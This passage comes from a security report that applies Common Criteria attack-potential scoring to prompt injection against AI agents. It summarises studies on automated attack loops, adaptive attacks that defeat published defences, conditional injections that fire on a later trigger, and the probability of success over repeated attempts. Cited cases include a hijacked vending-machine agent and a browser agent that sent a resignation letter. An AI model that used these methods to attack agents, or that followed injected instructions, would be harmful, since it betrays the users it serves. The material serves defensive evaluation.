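Using the correct names raised the success rate by at most 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 629 cases. A wrong name halved the success rate. An attacker who doesn't know the names therefore does better to leave them out than to guess, and one who copies a text addressed to a different model does better to change the model's name before using it.

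Later studies also suggest that attackers need little inside information. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which all 8,648 successful attacks came from people who hadn't been told which model they were attacking. Hofer and colleagues found that texts written for a known task succeeded about as often as texts written for many possible tasks. The success rates were 44.6 and 45.2 per cent respectively on Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 and 4.7 per cent on GPT-5. An agent's input usually already contains the details an attack needs, such as how to call a tool, so the text only has to direct the model to use them.

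Knowing an agent's tools may help an attacker. According to Nakibly and Babo's details of each attack, GPT-5.6 Luna carried out three of the nine attacks that named an agent's real tools or output fields, and five of the other 34. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the simulated agents' tools didn't exactly match those of the real agents.

The CEM was not written with AI agents in mind, so applying its levels takes some interpretation. Its factor concerns knowledge of the product, and an attack should get points only for knowledge it cannot do without. On that reading, the common cases come out as follows:

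| What the attack needs | Level | CEM points |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's email address | Public | 0 |
| The name of a model that the developer has announced | Public | 0 |
| A tool list in public documentation or code | Public | 0 |
| A tool list shared only under a non-disclosure agreement | Restricted | 3 |
| A tool list or system prompt that stays within the development team | Sensitive | 7 |
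| A system prompt known to a few individuals | Critical | 11 |
| Any of these after a leak | Public | 0 |

The victim's email address in the Gemini attacks therefore scores 0, not 3. If an address is hard to find, the time spent searching for it counts toward elapsed time.

A hidden system prompt is harder to rate because an attacker may be able to get the agent to reveal it. If so, the evaluator should score the time and skill needed to extract it and treat the prompt itself as public. Adding 7 points for secrecy would count the same obstacle twice.

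Participants in the indirect-injection competition had an advantage that doesn't fit any level. They could see the user's conversation with the agent before writing their texts, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to find out details such as a particular email's ID. This information concerns the user, not the product, and the attacker would first need some access to the victim's account to get it, so it makes more sense to score it under window of opportunity.

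The choice of level can change the feasibility rating. The expert's three-week injection scored 14 points with public information, which is medium feasibility. If it also required knowledge of a system prompt that only the development team had seen, the total would be 21 and the feasibility low. But the extra 7 points are justified only if the attack fails without that knowledge, and a generic text may work just as well. An evaluator can test this by running the attack with and without the secret information, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with the names.

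## How much automated attack generation reduces the skill, time and equipment needed

When a copied attack text fails, an attacker can use software to write a new one. If the software is fast and anyone can run it, finding a new attack takes little more effort than copying an old one. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is already true for many agents, though not for the best defended.

### How the software works

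Most of these programs run a loop with three language models. An attacker model writes an attack text, and the program puts it where the target agent will read it, such as in an email. A judge model scores how close the agent came to doing what the attacker wanted. The program then passes the score and the agent's response to the attacker model, which writes a new attempt. The program needs to send the agent input and see the result, but it doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

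Gradient search, which produced the gibberish texts in the transfer experiments, requires access to the target model's weights (the numbers set during training). An attacker can therefore run it only on models whose weights are available.

A third approach trains the attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and makes similar ones more likely. Most of the effort goes into training, before the first real attack.

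Hofer and colleagues compared the first two approaches on 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, with Qwen3-4B as the target and GPT-5 as the attacker model in the loop:

| | Loop with an attacker model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, texts written for one task | 44.6% | 23.0% |
| Success rate, texts written for many tasks | 45.2% | 24.1% |
| Time per run, one task | 0.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
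| Time per run, many tasks | 2.4 hours | 21.9 hours |

The times are for a single H200, a high-end data-centre processor. The loop was faster and about twice as successful, although it didn't use the weights. The weights didn't even help gradient search much. Replacing the gradient calculation with random choices gave a success rate of about 33 per cent in two of the four simulated settings, compared with 25 per cent for the original method.

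The choice of attacker model mattered more. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, texts written for many tasks succeeded only 10.7 per cent of the time. An attacker who rents a better model therefore gains some of its skill, and her attacks can improve when a developer releases a new model, even if she has learned nothing.

The loop's attacks on GPT-5 mostly failed, often because the agent asked the user a question instead of acting. Attacker models sometimes refused to help, and about 47 per cent of the searches with GPT-5-mini ended in an empty text or a refusal. That share fell to 23 per cent after the researchers changed the model's instructions. In some cases the model wrote an attack text that warned the target not to trust it. The judge was also unreliable. Only 52 per cent of the attacks it counted as successes against Qwen3-4B had worked.

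### What a search costs

An automated attack loop normally starts from scratch with each new task. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a program that keeps notes on which strategies worked, on which models and for which kinds of task. For each new task, it selects up to three relevant strategies for the attacker model, which gets ten attempts.

They tested it on 21 tasks from the indirect-injection competition and 30 from AgentDojo. These are the shares of tasks in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded:

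| Target | Competition tasks | AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The program had practised on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not on the other three models, so its notes were useful against unfamiliar models. The clear exception was Claude Opus 4.5, whose percentages correspond to one success in each set of tasks.

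Compiling the notes cost roughly $147 in model use, most of it for the attacker model, Claude Opus 4.7. With a subscription to Anthropic's coding tool, the additional cost was about $20. Wang and colleagues estimate that training an attacker with reinforcement learning typically takes around 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost over $100 for a model such as GPT-5, and the attacker often works poorly on other targets.

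The notes are in ordinary language, so someone else can give them to a cheaper model. A simple loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target succeeded on 14 per cent of the competition tasks without the notes and 52 per cent with them.

These sums are unlikely to deter anyone who expects to profit from an attack. The standards don't score money separately, and it affects a rating only when it makes equipment harder to obtain.

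### Searches against published defences

The agents in those experiments had no defences beyond the model's own training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce forbidden content. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

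The researchers tested eight of the defences on simulated agents from AgentDojo, using a search loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker model. They allowed up to 800 queries per task, each a trial of one candidate text. For comparison, they tried AgentDojo's standard attack template, which anyone can copy. The table covers two of the models and the seven defences that can be added to either. It omits the eighth defence, which is a specially trained model.

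| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
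| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. The next four defenses are separate models that scan for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since only the outside content could have prompted them.

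The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded on between 47 and 81 per cent of the tasks. An evaluator who tried only the copied template would have concluded that the agent was safe, so an agent's rating can't be based on published texts alone.

The defences made the search longer, but not by much. PIGuard caused the largest increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the median from 13 queries to 46, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent. The medians leave out tasks where the search failed, so they understate the effort. More than half the searches failed on GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting or PIGuard, so the median over all tasks would exceed 800 queries.

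Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, and deliberately gave the attacker generous resources. Their budget is therefore a poor guide to the least effort an attack requires. Most searches made little progress after the first 100 to 200 queries, and the researchers think several parallel searches would work better than one long one.

Knowing the defence made the search more successful on Llama 3.3 70B. It beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without being told about it, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker model had full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation. Under the CEM, a published paper is public knowledge, so even the more successful attack scores 0 for knowledge of the target.

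### People and software compared

In early 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that manual attacks on language models outperformed automated ones. By October, the gap was smaller. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the results of a competition they ran, which had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while at least one participant succeeded on each.

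But this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Individual results are more useful for rating, because the expertise factor describes one attacker or a small team. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program, so the program was already about as good as a committed competitor.

The strongest automated attacker described so far is a version of GPT-5.5 that was trained to attack other models while those models were trained to resist (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the attacker found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios from the indirect-injection competition, compared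 with 13 per cent for people.

The 13 per cent can't be compared directly with the 100 per cent in the earlier competition, where one success by anyone counted for the whole group. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate. Still, GPT-5.5 with no special training roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did considerably better when it could query the target first. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but an outsider doesn't need it to match a typical competitor.

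GPT-Red also worked against a deployed AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was a considerable advantage, because an outside attacker would have to build one or practise on the live agent, where somebody might notice.

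OpenAI had earlier trained an automated attacker against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent her resignation to her chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker could read the agent's private reasoning after each trial, which outsiders cannot. The company hopes this access and its computing power will let it find attacks before others do.

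Anthropic tests its Claude browser extension with a simpler attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. This is closer to what an outsider could do, so the results are a better measure of the effort a real attack needs.

By the reasoning of ENISA's rule on private laboratory procedures, an evaluator rating an attack that OpenAI finds with GPT-Red should consider what an outsider would have needed to find it. Even if OpenAI found the attack in an afternoon, that alone wouldn't justify rating it as one a layman could carry out.

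### Whose expertise counts

Someone who can only follow installation instructions may be able to run a search program written by an expert. The CEM's remark about freely distributed tools suggests rating the author's expertise while the program is private, and the user's once anyone can download it.

Suppose the expert from the earlier example, whose three-week search scored 14 points, publishes her search program but not the attack text. The table shows how many CEM points different attackers would then score, assuming they use only public information and can query the agent freely. The levels are interpretations of the evidence, since none of these studies rated its attacks this way.

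| Attacker | Elapsed time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who writes her own search program | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | Medium |
| Proficient person who runs the published program for a day | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | High |
| Layman who copies a working text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| Experts who train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red in three to six months | 10–17 | 6 | 7 | 23–30 | Low or very low |

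Publishing an attack-generation program lowers the total attack potential required almost as much as publishing an injection text. The effect probably lasts longer, because the program can generate a new text after a developer blocks a known one.

The smartcard tables show the same drop. Running a published program against a new product still counts as identification, because the attacker has to find a text that works on that product. Identification scores 4 for this attacker (1 for taking less than a day, 2 for proficiency and 1 for a laptop), compared with 11 for the expert who wrote the program. Exploitation scores 2 in both cases.

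The "Proficient" rating is cautious. The user has to connect the program to the target or a simulation of it, describe the goal and recognise when an attack has worked. A coding agent could probably do much of this for a layman, which would reduce the CEM total from 3 to 0. But researchers ran all of these experiments. A fair test would give the programs to people with no security background and time them.

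### Whether rented computing is standard equipment

The CEM classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment. This made sense when an attacker had to assemble them, but anyone with a credit card can now rent a comparable cluster by the hour.

Nasr and colleagues treat a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours as commodity hardware, and argue that a defence that fails against it provides no real computational security. That supports scoring rented computing as standard equipment, although an evaluator who follows the CEM's example literally would give it 4 points. The example is dated, and how hard the equipment is to obtain seems a better guide, at least for amounts of computing that a cloud provider will rent to a new customer.

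When the target is a hosted model such as GPT-5, as it often is, the attacker needs only a laptop and some accounts, because the attacker model, the target and the judge can all run on their developers' servers. The providers can close those accounts if they notice the attacks, but that affects the rating for window of opportunity, not the one for equipment.

Attackers can also rent more equipment to save time. Four gradient searches for a text that works on many tasks would take one H200 about 88 hours, which scores 1 point for elapsed time. With four rented processors, the searches would finish in under a day, which scores 0. If the evaluator classed the four processors as specialised equipment, the total would rise by 3 points, even though the attack would be quicker and hardly more difficult to arrange.

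Classing the equipment as standard or specialised changes the feasibility rating only when the score is near a boundary. A proficient person with a published program scores 3 with standard equipment and 7 with specialised equipment, and feasibility is high in both cases. An expert who needs a month and a rented cluster scores 10 if the cluster counts as standard equipment, which makes feasibility high, and 14 if it counts as specialised, which makes feasibility medium.

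Bespoke is the natural equipment rating for training a model like GPT-Red, because few organisations have the computing power or the starting model, and no one distributes the trained model.

### Whether strong defences require experts, clusters and months

The Gemini study estimated that an attacker would need skill, time and equipment, as well as inside knowledge, to get past its five assumed defences. The attacks on published defences suggest that attackers need much less. Even if an evaluator counts the researchers as experts (6 points) with specialised software (4), the attack would have to take three months (10) before its feasibility rating fell to low. The searches needed a median of at most 110 queries, and someone who already had the finished program would score about 3.

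The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of defences only partly overlap. Scanning models resemble the Gemini study's input validation and MELON resembles its A/B test, but none of the 12 defences isolates one agent's reading from another's or asks the user to confirm an action. The agents were also simulated and each defence was tested separately, while a company can combine several defences and watch for repeated attempts.

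Defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any outside content may deserve more credit than the Gemini study gave them. An instruction in an email can't add a new action to the plan, which makes this approach similar to control flow integrity. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out because the attack was certain to fail in most of the tasks they had chosen.

For those tasks, the right CEM level for window of opportunity is "none", so an expert with a computing cluster and six months would do no better than a layman. But an agent can't plan everything in advance if its next step depends on what an email says, and Nasr and colleagues note that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

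It therefore seems unwise to assume by default that attacking a defended agent takes an expert, a computing cluster and months of work. Many filters only add some queries to an automated search, while restricting the agent's actions can rule out an attack altogether. An evaluator should give points for months of work only after a serious attempt has taken that long.

### Agents that became harder to attack

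Training has made some models much more resistant. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4 per cent. OpenAI also reports that one class of direct attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests did not include the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so attacks should succeed even less often against a complete product.

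Copied texts did even worse. Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, and none worked, although the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success. An attacker can therefore no longer score 0 on this model, at least with those texts.

GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so its results against GPT-Red may overstate its resistance to other attackers. The researchers also tested it on especially strong attacks and on kinds of task kept out of its training. Depending on the test, it resisted an average of just over 50 per cent to 89 per cent of the attacks. Grading errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures, but probably not all.

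Anthropic's models show a similar trend. The news site The Decoder, citing the company's documentation, reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

Resistance can also vary with the agent's task. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, while attacks on the same model operating a graphical interface had a 57.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. A product that uses the model for both tasks needs a separate rating for each.

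It is harder to say how many points these improvements are worth. A success rate of 2 per cent after 15 attempts shows that 15 attempts are usually too few, but not how much more effort the attacker needs, which could be 50 more attempts or a year of work. If only a system like GPT-Red could find an attack, the total would be 23 to 30 points and the feasibility would be low or very low, roughly as the Gemini study assumed.

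The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are a reason for caution about that conclusion. PIMiner succeeded on only two of the 51 tasks it tried against the model, but competitors had already written at least 44 attack texts that worked against it, and nothing suggests that they needed special equipment. Even if each text had taken an expert a month on a laptop, the total would be 10 points (6 for expertise and 4 for time), and the attack feasibility would still be high.

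## How to score an attack that succeeds only some of the time

An agent may follow an attack text on one run and ignore the same text on the next. A copied text that works once in a hundred tries can still score a total of 0 on the five factors, the same as one that works every time. Nobody seems to have published a rule for counting the success rate in an attack potential score for prompt injection, but the Common Evaluation Methodology contains a worked example that comes close to such a rule.

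### Guessing a pass number

The example in the Common Criteria manual is a system whose users log in with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4 are not allowed. The evaluator assumes the worst case, a user who picks only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digit, and excluding the 14 runs leaves 5,026 possible pass numbers.

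An attacker needs about 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failure, but the failure count resets after five minutes. The attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it, so the average attack takes about 42 hours.

The manual gives this attack a total of 1, because a layman can carry it out within days using standard equipment and no knowledge of the system. It classes the result as below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0. The total is also doubtful, because the example assumes "easy" access, which adds 1 point, and 42 hours adds another, for a total of 2. Easy access also means less than a day, so a strict evaluator would choose "moderate" and get 5. The verdict is the same for all three totals, because a system fails every grade if a successful attack on it scores below 10.

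The method carries over to prompt injection. It converts the chance of success into an average number of tries, and the tries into time. The speed of guessing strongly affects the rating. If the terminal allowed only one guess an hour for the same 5,026 numbers, the average attack would take 105 days (13 points) and require access for more than a month (10 points). The total would be 23, which is High.

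### From a success rate to points

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 per cent, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The average number of attempts before the first success is 1/p, which is also 100. The time this takes depends on how often the attacker can try:

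| One attempt every | Average time to first success | CEM points for elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0 |
| Hour | About 4 days | 1 |
| Day | 100 days | 13 |
| Week | Nearly two years | 19 |

This table applies the pass-number method to injection, which the manual does not do. If the other four factors score 0, the attack feasibility is high in the first three rows and medium in the last. Under ISO/SAE 21434's coarser steps, 100 days scores 17, so the third row would also be medium.

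A failed injection rules nothing out, whereas each wrong guess at a pass number eliminates a number, so the guesser is certain to succeed by the 5,026th attempt. After 100 injection attempts, 37 per cent of attackers would still have failed, and an attacker who wanted a 95 per cent chance of success would need about 300. An evaluator should therefore state the chance of success that the score assumes, because at one attempt a day the difference between 100 and 300 attempts changes the score by 6 points.

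### One victim or ten thousand

If an attack text works only 0.1 per cent of the time, an attacker who emails it to one person 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming independent attempts. If she emails it once to each of 10,000 people, she can expect about ten successes. Software can send the emails, so the second attack takes hardly more effort than the first.

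The right calculation depends on what the attacker wants. Someone after a particular finance director's mail has one target, while a thief who wants any working password can target many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the second case, in which one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. That would require an email that always works. One that works 0.1 per cent of the time would succeed in one of the thousand inboxes on average.

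For the mass mailing, the CEM's "unlimited" level, at 0 points, seems right if the attacker has a list of addresses and nobody is likely to notice the failures. Read literally, the CEM would give the mailing 10 points, because it would count as an attack that needs at least a hundred samples of the product. But that level exists because samples can be hard to obtain.

### Why repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts

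An average success rate of 1 per cent can mean that every agent follows the injected text one time in a hundred, or that one agent in a hundred follows it every time, because of its model or settings, and the rest never do. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen agent has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 1 per cent chance in the second.

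Real attempts fall in between, because they share a model, a task and often similar wording. An evaluator can compare the formula with published results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if independent |
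|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The gap is widest after many attempts. If attempts were independent, the attack's success rate against Opus 4.6 would have exceeded 78.6 per cent after only eight attempts. The results for Fable 5.1 fit the formula, but its rate is based on five successes in 7,124 runs, too few to reveal a pattern.

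The same thing happened in US government tests, where repeating the attacks several times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If the attempts had been independent, two would have been enough to raise it to about 82 per cent. NIST concluded that testing each attack several times may give more realistic results, and that results for individual tasks can be informative as well as the average.

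Correlation between attempts can change a score considerably. By the formula, an attacker would need 21 attempts to reach a 63 per cent chance of success against Opus 4.5, but in the benchmark it took 100. At one attempt a day, 21 attempts take three weeks (4 points) and 100 take more than three months (13 points). An evaluator who extrapolates from a single-attempt rate will therefore make the attack look easier than it is, at least when all the attempts target one victim.

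Correlation between attempts doesn't change the expected number of successes across many victims. If an injected text has a 0.1 per cent chance of working on each of 10,000 people, the expected number of successes is ten whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all 10,000 use the same assistant, the successes may cluster, so that most texts work on nobody and an occasional one works on nearly everybody. The company that runs the assistant would probably find that worse than about ten successes from each text.

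### The conditions behind the current figures

Anthropic's September 2026 results come from a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios in which models code, use tools or operate graphical interfaces. It contains 1,804 attack texts, which Gray Swan chose from its competitions because they worked on several models. Claude ran without its protections against prompt injection but with its filters for dangerous cyber and biology requests. Those filters redirected 23 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, with no apparent loss of resistance.

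Most of the successful attacks against Fable 5.1 involved graphical interfaces, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and zero in tool use. A product fails a Common Criteria evaluation if even one successful attack scores too low for the product's grade. A product that does all three kinds of work should therefore get the score of its weakest task. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models, at 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most of those models were between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic has since upgraded Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

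OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages for single attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on the Sol version, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on Sol could be anywhere from 3.77 per cent, if repetition never helps, to about 44 per cent, if the attempts are independent. That range is too wide to give a useful estimate of how long an attacker would need.

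Safeguards can reduce an attack's success rate without changing its score for elapsed time. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, adaptive attacks succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. If the attempts were independent, the average number needed for a success would rise from 14 to 48. At one attempt a minute, an attacker would still succeed within an hour on average, so the attack would score 0 for elapsed time in both cases.

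### Whether benchmark rates say anything about the best attack

A model's success rate on a benchmark depends a good deal on which attack texts the benchmark includes, and an attacker needs only the best one. In the indirect-injection competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate was 2.5 per cent when the organisers reran successful texts, and 4.7 per cent with Gray Swan's strongest attacks.

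Claude Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent in the Gray Swan results published at its release and 4.8 per cent in September. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attack texts. It had also turned on the cyber and biology filters, so the new texts are probably the main reason for the increase. The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. Luna had the lowest rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, but it did worse than Terra in the replay of attacks from GitHub.

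The average success rate across attack texts is a lower bound on the exposure of the agent as tested, because the best text must work at least as often as the average one. A high average is therefore good evidence that attacks are easy, but a low average is much weaker evidence that they are hard, since a better text may exist and attackers can use software to search for it.

An attack's true success rate can be above zero even if every test attempt fails. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If the attempts were independent, an agent with a true attack success rate of 1.5 per cent would also resist 200 in a row about one time in 20. An attacker who made one attempt against each of 10,000 such agents could expect 150 successes.

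The bound may not hold for a product with safeguards that the test left out. Anthropic says some of its tests favour the attacker, who can optimise against the test scenarios and make many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the target's setup in such detail, and repeated attempts increase the chance that somebody notices. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a live product.

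The averages also mix finding an attack with repeating it. Competitors succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.5 per cent of attempts, or about once in every 200. But at least half of the successful texts worked again in the rerun, so someone who copied one would need about two tries. NIST, writing about the same competition, notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model. An evaluator should therefore use the low rate across all attempts to score identification, and the much higher rate for a successful text to score exploitation.

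### What window of opportunity means for an attack text

The number of attempts an attacker can make depends partly on her window of opportunity. For an attack text, that window depends on who controls when the agent reads the text, whether anyone notices failed attempts, and whether the victim can block the sender.

Stappen and colleagues separate the *poison path*, by which text reaches a place where the agent can read it, from the *trigger path*, the events that make the agent read it. In EchoLeak, the poison path was the malicious email, and the trigger was the user's routine question. In CurXecute, a flaw in the code editor Cursor, the attacker posted text in a public Slack channel, which had no effect until a user asked the agent to look at that channel.

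In both cases the attacker controlled the poison path but had to wait for the trigger. If an agent checks new messages by itself, she controls the timing too. Otherwise, her chance of success is:

chance that the agent reads the text × chance that it follows the text once it has read it

If one email in five comes up in an answer and the agent follows the injected text 5 per cent of the time, the attack's overall chance of success is 1 per cent. Injection benchmarks normally measure only how often the agent follows the text, because the test gives it the text directly. Stappen and colleagues' model doesn't estimate how often the email comes up either.

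Waiting takes little effort, because a text in an inbox or a bug report needs no further work. The wait should add points only if the attacker has to do something to keep the text in place. If the text always disappears before the agent reads it, the right level is "none".

Failures matter more if somebody notices them. An agent that refuses an instruction may tell its owner about the odd request, and she may then block the sender. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a block. If the attempts are independent and the attacker continues until she succeeds or is blocked, her chance of success is:

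p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding (p) and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of getting the attacker blocked (d), her chance of ever succeeding is about 9 per cent, however many times she tries. If only one failure in a hundred leads to a block, that chance rises to about 50 per cent. Reporting failed injections can therefore protect a user even when it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

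Blocking a sender works less well if the attacker can open another email account. Similarly, the CEM says that regular patrols may prevent an attacker from spending two weeks in a building undetected, but that this reasoning doesn't apply to a product she can reach over a network. A filter that recognises the attack text would be a better obstacle, because the attacker would have to rewrite the text as well as change her address.

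An attacker can also avoid detection by practising elsewhere. The CEM notes that some attacks need considerable work offline and only brief access to the target. If she subscribes to the same assistant as the victim, she can make her failed attempts on her own account, where the victim won't see them, though the provider might. If an injected text works every time on her copy, it will probably work on a victim's copy with the same settings.

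On this reading, the CEM levels might apply as follows:

| What the attacker has to do | Level | CEM points |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on her own copy, then send one message | Unlimited | 0 |
| Send the victim several messages within a day, with some risk of discovery | Easy | 1 |
| Keep sending messages for up to a month without being blocked | Moderate | 4 |
| Keep sending messages for longer than a month without being blocked | Difficult | 10 |
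| Make more attempts than the victim's defences can ever allow | None | No points: not exploitable |

An attack that needs one message a day to the same person for 100 days would score 13 for time and 10 for access, for a total of 23, which is a low feasibility rating. The same attack would score 0 if the attacker could spend an afternoon testing on her own account and find injection text that works reliably. Evaluators should use the lower score unless something prevents the attacker from practicing, because an attacker would choose the easier method.

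Automotive researchers have begun to estimate probabilities for this factor. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker and a target on British motorways to estimate how likely a Bluetooth attack is to succeed. A similar simulation of an email assistant could estimate how often the assistant retrieves a stranger's message and how often its owner notices a failed attempt.

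### Injections that wait for a condition

An attacker can gain some control over timing by making the instruction conditional. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman et al., 2026) studied texts that tell an agent to act only after a later event, such as the user thanking it. The agent reads the text during an ordinary task and behaves normally, then carries out the planted instruction when the user thanks it one turn later. The attacker can't see the conversation, so they have to guess in advance what the user will say.

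In trials on nine deployed agents, including coding tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, conditional texts succeeded 43 to 83 per cent of the time, while plain instructions with the same goal succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. The plain instructions were deliberately naive, so a skilled attacker might narrow the gap by writing better ones. Each agent had only 30 trials, so a measured rate of 43 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 27 to 61 per cent.

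In a larger test on seven models with simulated tools, the average rates were 16.5 per cent for conditional texts and 2.4 per cent for plain ones. The most effective conditions were phrases people use to end a conversation, when they are probably paying less attention to what the agent does.

A few extra words can therefore change the number of attempts an attacker needs without changing her skill, equipment or knowledge. At one attempt a day, a text that works 3 per cent of the time takes 33 days on average to succeed and scores 7 points, while one that works 43 per cent of the time takes two or three days and scores 1. A test that stops after the agent's first reply would count all of these delayed successes as failures.

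Conditions could also make mass mailing harder to notice. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a text could name a particular person or organisation and do nothing in any other inbox. If this works, an attacker could send the text widely with fewer visible failures, and the window of opportunity would stay close to unlimited.

The delay also gives the defender time to filter the text before the condition occurs. Existing filters caught at most 53 per cent of the conditional texts when the researchers set them to flag 1 per cent of harmless documents. A detector trained on such texts reduced the success rate in simulated tasks from 34.3 to 3.0 per cent, but it flagged about one harmless document in 20. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 33 tries on average instead of three. The researchers say they did not harden the detector against attackers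 who change the wording to evade it, so such attackers may need fewer tries.

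## Whether raters agree and how long a rating stays valid

A company that cites a feasibility rating as evidence that its assistant is secure assumes that another competent analyst would have given the same rating and that the rating still holds. Nobody seems to have tested whether analysts agree when they rate prompt injection, under any scoring method. The best evidence on agreement comes from people who rated ordinary software flaws with CVSS.

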